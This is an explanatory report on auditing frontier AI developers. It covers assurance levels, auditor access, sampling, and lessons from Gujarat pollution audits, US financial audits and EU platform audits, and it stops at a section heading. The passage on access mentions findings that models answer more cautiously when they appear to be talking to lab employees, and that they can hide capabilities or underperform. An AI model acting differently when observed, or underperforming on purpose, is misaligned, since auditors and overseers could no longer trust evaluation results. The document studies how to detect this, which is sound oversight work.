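# Frontier AI auditing: independence, assurance levels and the reporting of results

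## What an audit is and what it can establish

Frontier AI auditing is the examination of the most capable AI developers by outside parties, who see non-public information and then report how far others can believe the developers' claims about safety and security. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google; each law on the subject sets its own threshold. The field is young and borrows most of its vocabulary from accountancy. In September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of such a company involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

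Audits are needed because outsiders can check little for themselves. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a document, often called a "system card", that describes its tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it added. Outsiders can read the document and try the product. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader judge whether the result generalises or whether the company softened or withheld a bad one. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since details of a chemical or biological threat could help an attacker. Developers also use some models only inside the company, so the public cannot try them at all.

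The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to ship before its rivals and also decides whether its system is too dangerous to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. More openness would ease the first difficulty but would do little about this conflict of interest, which is why other industries have an outsider read the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

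### The three parties

An audit involves three parties: the company being examined (the auditee), the auditor, and the people who rely on the auditor's report. In the case of AI, those people may be regulators, customers, insurers, investors or the general public. The same three-party structure underlies *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). "Assurance" means the confidence that an auditor's work entitles a reader to place in the conclusion.

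Under this standard, the auditor cannot also be the auditee, the party that commissions the work, or a user of the report. The auditee may use the report but ordinarily cannot be its only user; work that an expert does purely for the client's benefit is consulting. The auditor must also be independent, both in its state of mind and in how it appears to others. Someone must agree the terms with the auditor, and the IAASB allows a legislature or the report's users to do so. Often the auditee does, which leads to what critics call the auditee-pays model, in which the company selects and pays its own auditor.

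An audit can take two forms. In an attestation engagement, the company makes a statement about itself, which the auditor then checks. This form would suit a developer's risk report, its written argument about how much risk its models pose. In a direct engagement, the auditor takes the measurements, for instance by running its own tests on the model, and reports the result with a conclusion.

ISAE 3000 is thirteen years old but still current for this purpose. ISSA 5000 will replace it for sustainability information from 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no general successor and no standard for AI, only some information-gathering on other specialised kinds of assurance. An AI auditor can use ISAE 3000 without being an accountant, but must follow ethics and quality control rules at least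 as demanding as those for accountants.

### Audits, evaluations and inspections

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that support different conclusions. Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives a novice no useful help in making a nerve agent, and that it released the model only after the tests its safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies and manages severe risks.

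An evaluation measures what a model, system or organisation does, as when chemists put questions to a model and score its answers. Verification settles whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that it ran its tests on the same version that it later released. An audit may draw on both. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically gathers evidence about the company's claims or conduct and states a conclusion, measured against stated criteria. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, groups all three under "third-party assessment". An audit that relies on a poor evaluation will share its faults, and the overview warns that evaluations which reliably measure what their designers intend remain very hard to build.

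Certification goes further than an audit report. A certifier declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard, often based on an audit and on condition that the holder keeps meeting the standard. A government inspector has the legal power to demand entry and records, whereas a private auditor depends on a contract or on a law that obliges the company to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that government agencies cannot match industry salaries, and that spreading authority across more organisations makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

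### Criteria, evidence, scope and materiality

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the evidence, such as a statute, a technical standard or the company's own promises. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. The choice of criteria can decide the result. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and the two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about the same shop. An auditor can check very little against a safety framework that promises only "adequate" safeguards, but if the framework forbids release until a named officer has approved a specified test, the auditor can look for a signature and a date.

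When a company wrote the criteria for its own audit, even a flawless audit establishes only that the company kept its promises, which may have been weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge developers against regulation and industry best practice as well, and to set their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor can inspect records, watch a process, question staff, recompute a figure or repeat a procedure. At an AI developer, repeating a procedure could mean rerunning the company's own capability tests. The company also signs a letter confirming that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of, and the auditor has to weigh that letter against the other evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor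 given a million documents is as helpless as one given none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily".

An audit's scope is the part of the company and the period of time that it covers. A conclusion about a process ordinarily applies only to the period examined, which is a limitation in an industry that changes its products every few weeks. Readers can also mistake a finding about one part of the company for a finding about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give the example of a developer that protects its public interface well but its stored model weights badly. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

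An error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people relying on the audit report. If a company obeyed nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth, the auditor must judge whether it complied as a whole, and the seriousness of the breach matters more than the number of provisions obeyed. Skipping a bioweapons test, for example, is more serious than filing a form late. Financial auditors have thresholds to start from, but there is no agreement yet on how much an AI model's capabilities must change before an earlier audit conclusion no longer holds.

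### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB recognises two strengths of conclusion and defines them by the risk that the auditor gives a wrong one when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. Adapted to a frontier developer, the model wording would run:

> In our opinion, the developer complied with its safety framework, in all material respects, when it released the model.

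For limited assurance the auditor does less, accepts a higher risk of error and words the conclusion negatively:

> Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer departed from its safety framework in any material respect.

Limited and reasonable assurance can require very different work, even though the sentences that report them sound similar to a casual reader. Suppose the framework requires a review board to approve each release. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the board's chair, read a summary of its decisions and ask about anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must judge whether the control is well designed and confirm that it exists by doing more than asking. If the auditor intends to rely on the control, it must also test whether the control worked, for example by matching minutes to release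 dates and looking for releases that had no meeting. Even for limited assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to do further work to settle the matter if something suggests a material misstatement.

Limited assurance ranges from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance, so the label alone is not very informative. The IAASB therefore requires the auditor to summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is normally quantified.

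Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors examine only a selection of the material, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. People tend to believe that an audit rules out fraud, although the auditor undertook to do less than that. Brundage and colleagues borrow the accounting term "expectations gap" for this difference. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, with the upper levels meant to deal with deliberate deception.

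An auditor working at either level can reach four kinds of opinion.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What it might look like at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("unmodified" in ISAE 3000) | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material problem | The releases followed the safety framework |
| Qualified | A material problem, or a gap in the evidence, affects a limited part | The releases followed the framework except for one that skipped a required test |
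| Adverse | A material problem runs through the whole | Staff routinely released models before finishing the required tests |
| Disclaimer | The gap in the evidence is too wide for any conclusion | The company withheld its records on every model it used internally |

A disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach a conclusion, though it is easily misread as a mild form of failure. Under ISAE 3000, if the client proposes limits that the auditor expects to end in a disclaimer, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. If the company restricts access partway through, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This discourages secrecy, but some secrets are worth keeping, so the proposal also includes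 arbitration for disputes.

### Depths of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the distinction between black-box, gray-box and white-box access from software testing and adapts it to AI models.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. For example, the auditor can ask for working attack code in a thousand phrasings and count how often the model complies. The auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, so may not learn whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee looks weaker since August 2026, when the non-profit lab Transluce reported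 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The effects were small on average, Krywko notes, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the shift harder to detect.

Gray-box access lets an auditor see some of the model's internals, which might include the probability it assigned to each possible next word or some of the activity inside the network. Many writers also count access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as gray-box access. Reading it can help an auditor tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

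White-box access covers everything in the model, including its weights. An auditor can then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for dangerous abilities that were present but hidden. The auditor can also use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, which is faster and more reliable than guessing from outside. This access also increases the risk of leaks. One compromise is to let the auditor run such tests through a controlled interface that prevents copying the weights.

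Researchers do not use the access labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues sometimes place the chain of thought under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it as gray-box. If an audit report gives only the label, readers cannot be sure whether the auditor saw the chain of thought. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods it used.

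An auditor also needs information that a model's weights don't contain. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's internal test results. To find out who approved a model's release, and whether that person had read the test results first, the auditor needs minutes, logs and interviews. The auditor also needs time, and Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

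### What a sample can show

Simple arithmetic shows how access and independence determine assurance. If a developer has made a large number of release decisions, counting minor updates and internal tools, and 5% of them broke its own rules, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no breach is 0.95^*n*. That chance is about 60% for a sample of 10 and about 5% for a sample of 59.

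A clean sample of ten files is poor evidence of compliance, because a company that breaks its rules 5% of the time would produce one more often than not. A clean sample of 59 is decent evidence that the breach rate is below 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero. To have a 95% chance of catching a company that breaks its rules 1% of the time, the auditor needs 299 files. If one release in a thousand is disastrous, a random sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including it, so an auditor concerned about such a release does better to examine the riskiest decisions directly.

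Important releases are also few enough that an auditor might as well examine all of them. If a developer has made forty and two broke the rules, a random sample of ten will miss both 56% of the time, and the auditor would have to examine 31 to bring that chance below 5%.

The 60% and 5% figures hold only if the sample is random. If the company picks the sample, it can hand over 59 clean files, or even 500, because 950 of the thousand decisions are clean, and the auditor will miss every breach. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff asked for examples will naturally send the tidy ones. A random sample from an incomplete list fails in the same way. If the company's register leaves out models that it used only internally, the auditor will learn nothing about them, however many entries are sampled. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty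 of verification at high levels of assurance.

Partial access also weakens an audit. Suppose the company redacts enough of each file that the auditor recognises only half the breaches in front of it. The sample of 59 then has about a 22% chance of revealing no breaches, and the auditor needs 119 files to bring that chance back down to 5%. Enlarging the sample works only if the redactions are random, because the auditor can't find a breach in any number of files if the passage that would reveal it is always covered.

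Extra work cannot make up for a lack of independence. Suppose the auditor chooses the 59 files itself and reads them in full, but would keep quiet about its findings one time in five because it wants next year's contract. The chance of a clean report on this rule-breaking company rises from 5% to about 24%. Reading more files cannot bring that chance below 20%, because the auditor suppresses the finding after it has the evidence.

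## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Gujarat's pollution audits and US financial audits

Outsiders usually find it hard to tell how often auditors stay quiet to keep a client, because they see only the auditor's report and have nothing to compare it with. Two older audit systems offer some evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who selected and paid pollution auditors and then checked the auditors' readings against independent ones. In the United States, Congress let companies keep paying their own financial auditors but banned some conflicts of interest and set up a public body to inspect the auditors' work.

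### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that were respectable on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

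The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, and some said a report could be bought for 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

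The researchers and the regulator tested an alternative during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. Their sample was all 473 plants required to hire a private auditor in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

The research team randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, whatever the auditor reported. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

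To score accuracy, they took each pollutant and calculated

*d* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged *d* over six measures of water pollution and over three of air pollution, and took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

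Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors did not know about these visits, and the results did not affect their pay.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

At the plants that hired their own auditors, the audit reports were highly inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed compliance.

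The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. At plants in the treatment group, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result, nor can the extra income alone, because a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients.

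The researchers also measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audit visits, and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the treatment plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the average effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

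Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports led plants to pollute less only where the owners had reason to fear the regulator's response.

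### What the experiment can separate

Every plant in the treatment group received randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The sample was too small to test them one at a time. Auditors' bonuses for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling as they got cleaner, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This is consistent with an effect of the bonuses, but the researchers did not randomise when they started, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could also explain the rise.

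Duflo and colleagues expect the elements to work poorly alone. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. With checks but no random assignment, auditors would still win clients by being known as lenient. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip them.

The Gujarat result applies better to some parts of an AI audit than to others. Particulate matter has a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and a second technician can sample the same chimney ten days later. Both the repeat checks and the accuracy bonuses depend on this. Some AI audit work can also be repeated, such as capability tests and the reading of approval records. But an auditor may also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, and a second auditor's disagreement would not show that the first was dishonest.

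Assigning auditors and paying them from a pool are easier to copy than the checks because they require no measurement, but the Gujarat study provides no evidence on what they achieve without the checks. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the study. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments should probably last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in finance. They also warn that the checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period than the study's two years.

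Gujarat kept random assignment. According to J-PAL, software has matched auditors to plants across the state since March 2015, without input from the regulator or the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. India's national rules are less clear about who chooses the auditor. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change in August 2025, require random assignment in one rule, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks. The rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that arises from how auditors are paid.

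### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The American reform followed a scandal at Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. Enron had used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts. Andersen's fees for 2000 were $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, according to the proxy statement Enron sent to shareholders before its 2001 annual meeting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

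In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal e-mail about the meeting recorded worries about Enron's partnerships and a remark that fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client, and a month later, after Enron complained, it removed Carl Bass from the account. Bass was a technical specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time the firm had lost its clients and most of its staff.

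Nobody can say how much of this the consulting fees caused. The audit fee alone was large enough to give the auditor a reason to want to keep the client, which matters for judging what Congress did next.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an auditor from selling a listed client most of the services that had compromised Andersen. The banned services include bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. An auditor may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

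Under the Act, a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The committee consists of directors who may not take any fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. They have less reason than managers to want a lenient auditor, although they still serve the company and spend its money.

The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five consecutive years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. The Act also created a cooling-off period, which bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

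Some of these rules would have made little difference at Enron. Its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had left Andersen for Enron in 1991, so a one-year gap would not have affected him. Even with a ban on consulting, which would have removed much of the $27 million in non-audit fees, Andersen would still have earned $25 million from the audit. Rotation may not help much either, because a new auditor has the same incentives as the old one if the client chooses both. In Gujarat, audit firms already had to leave a plant after three years, and their reports were still false.

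The largest change was the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC oversees. Until then the accounting profession had mostly reviewed itself. Firms that audit US-listed companies must now register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and can discipline them. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer.

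A compulsory levy provides most of the board's money. The levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The board's inspectors therefore have pooled funding, as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment did, while American auditors still depend on their clients for their fees.

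### What the inspectors find

The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a serious deficiency. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures the board published in August 2026 for the six largest firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

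| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results are worse outside this group. The rate across all firms the board inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In a separate programme for auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found fault with 66% of the audits they picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

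A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still be correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes three deficient audits out of 64, and the inspection did not lead to a correction of the accounts or the auditor's opinion in any of the three. In one of them, the audit of a consumer goods company, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to calculate some of the recorded revenue, and one of its samples was too small.

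The rates do not describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose the audits they think are riskiest and then read only part of each file. At Deloitte, they chose 48 of the 64 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four. None of the 24 audits picked at random across 2024 and 2025 had a serious deficiency, but a firm with serious deficiencies in 12% of its audits would get the same result about one time in twenty.

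PCAOB inspectors also work from the auditor's own file and the company's public statements. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so the PCAOB says it often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. Its inspectors can establish that an auditor did too little work, but they would struggle to catch one who documented the work well and reached a false conclusion. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors' readings by going back to the chimney and measuring emissions there again.

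### The board in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Canadian Accountant reports. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

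In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019 (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The 2027 budget is lower still, at $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the board was planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

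Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control, the internal procedures by which the firm supervises its audits. On 2 November the SEC approved changes to the quality control standard that underlies this plan (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). In June the board had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The new emphasis could leave the public knowing less, because the board publishes deficiencies in individual audits straight away, with the clients' names removed, but under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it may publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within twelve months.

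Enforcement continues. On 30 September, a federal court ruled for the PCAOB in a challenge by two auditors facing disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). The SEC is also recruiting its own team to pursue basic audit failures, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

The upheaval has made the latest deficiency rates harder to trust. George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer in the board's general counsel's office, questions them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the Big Four's combined rate should have been between 14% and 17% on the earlier trend, instead of 8%. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The four reports were also dated over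 a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. EY's report came last and showed the steepest improvement. Firms may contest a draft report, and Kramer suspects that some persuaded the board to remove findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. His odds rule out chance in the selection of audits, but the rate would also change if inspectors changed which audits they considered risky, and the board warns against comparing years. The Big Four's rate was also low in 2020, at 12%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Act keeps exchanges between the firms and the board confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

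### What each reform supports

The evidence from Gujarat is stronger but narrower than the evidence from US financial audits. The researchers had a comparison group and independent pollution readings, so they can conclude that the package of reforms as a whole made auditors more truthful. Their results support having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, provided that someone also checks the auditor's work and a regulator acts on the reports.

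The American reform added an inspector but left companies paying their own auditors, and it had no comparison group. Its main statistic comes from the inspector, so it can fall because audits improved or because the inspector became more lenient. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that routine inspection by a publicly accountable body can reveal weak audits that nobody outside the firms would otherwise know about. After two decades, inspections were still finding serious gaps in more than a third of the audits examined. Readers cannot tell from the inspection reports whether those gaps come from the auditors' dependence on clients or from ordinary causes such as tight deadlines.

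An inspector also depends on whoever controls its budget and leadership. The PCAOB does not need to please the firms it inspects to get its budget, but the SEC approves that budget and appoints the board, and a new administration changed both within about a year. Gujarat addressed a similar problem by having software assign the auditors, which gives officials less influence over the assignments.

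Proponents of AI developer audits have borrowed from both models, proposing pooled payment for auditors and a counterpart of the PCAOB to inspect them. One regulator could run the pool and inspect the auditors. It would need the power to check the developer's models and records directly, as the colleges in Gujarat rechecked the chimneys, because an inspector who reads only the auditor's file will miss whatever the auditor left out.

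## Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since August 2023. As in US financial auditing, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. But the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, also investigates some of them itself. Its findings can be used to check the audits, as the repeat pollution readings were in Gujarat. The check is rougher here because the Commission chooses cases where it suspects a violation, and many of its findings are still preliminary.

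### What the Act requires

Article 37 requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nineteen services came under it in 2023, and 25 were subject to audit by 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The auditor checks whether the platform met the Act's obligations, which range from publishing a contact address to handling reports of illegal content. The broadest obligations, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, for example to elections, public health or children, and to take effective measures to reduce them.

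The Act's text, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, sets three specific tests of independence. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) includes staff training and trial tests of content moderation among the forbidden services, but a platform may still use the firm that audits its accounts. The platform must check that its auditor qualifies.

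Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor descriptions of its internal controls, explanations of its relevant algorithms and the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. It must then provide prompt access to all the data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises needed for the audit. The auditor chooses its own samples and must justify their size in the report.

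The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two usual levels, on every obligation. It then gives one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why, and in practice this has become a fourth result.

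If the audit opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to respond with an "audit implementation report", in which it adopts each recommendation or justifies refusing it. The platform publishes the audit report and this response about three months after the audit, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, and may first remove confidential information.

### The first audit of X

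The consultancy FTI Consulting, for example, audited the social network X, formerly Twitter, and reported the results in *Independent Audit* (2024). A team of ten worked from 17 March to 26 August 2024 and covered the year from 24 August 2023. The audit's scope included 78 provisions of the Act.

FTI declared that its fee did not depend on the result and that it had checked for conflicts of interest. Its specific statement about other work for X covers only the audit team, although the Act's condition applies to the whole firm. FTI also defined reasonable assurance loosely, as comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", whereas the Commission's definition requires a high level of assurance.

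FTI found that X met many of the simpler obligations, such as publishing its terms in every EU language, having people review users' complaints and being ready to respond to a crisis. FTI based some of these findings on tests. X had told the auditors that its form for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but they found that it worked worldwide.

Other findings were critical of X. "Verified" accounts and those with many followers seemed to get different treatment when they broke the rules. X had no reliable process for catching manipulative design, and it relied on users to state their own age. FTI nonetheless accepted X's figure that about 3% of its users were minors, and therefore excused X from writing simplified terms for children.

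FTI's harshest findings concerned systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, and that X's measures against systemic risks were ineffective. X had also failed to examine the risks of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which it leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people.

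FTI lacked the evidence to determine whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI also gave no conclusion on whether X kept the documents behind its risk assessment. FTI's summary, however, states that X did not keep them. Some evidence was missing because X considered it commercially or legally privileged, and the summary does not identify the areas affected. FTI's overall opinion was negative, and it noted that a single failure would have been enough for a negative opinion.

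X published its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) a month later. It had already fixed a contact page that sent people to the wrong form. It promised to explain its use of algorithms in moderation more fully by mid-2025, and to add the missing grounds for complaints to its next transparency report. It refused to change how it treats prominent accounts, arguing that their posts spread further and so need moderators' attention first. X also rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

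X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO's report, dated 1 September 2025 according to X's *Audit implementation report* (2025), covers the period up to 30 June 2025. BDO gave no conclusion on any obligation that the Commission was investigating, so it neither confirmed nor rejected FTI's main criticisms.

The Act does not prevent a platform from replacing a critical auditor, and X's decision to switch recalls Enron's complaint about Carl Bass. But X may have had other reasons, and a new auditor can also be more critical than the old one. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, was the only other platform to switch after the first round. KPMG had given no conclusion on AliExpress's handling of systemic risk, but FTI, the platform's auditor by 2026, criticised it.

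### Three yearly rounds

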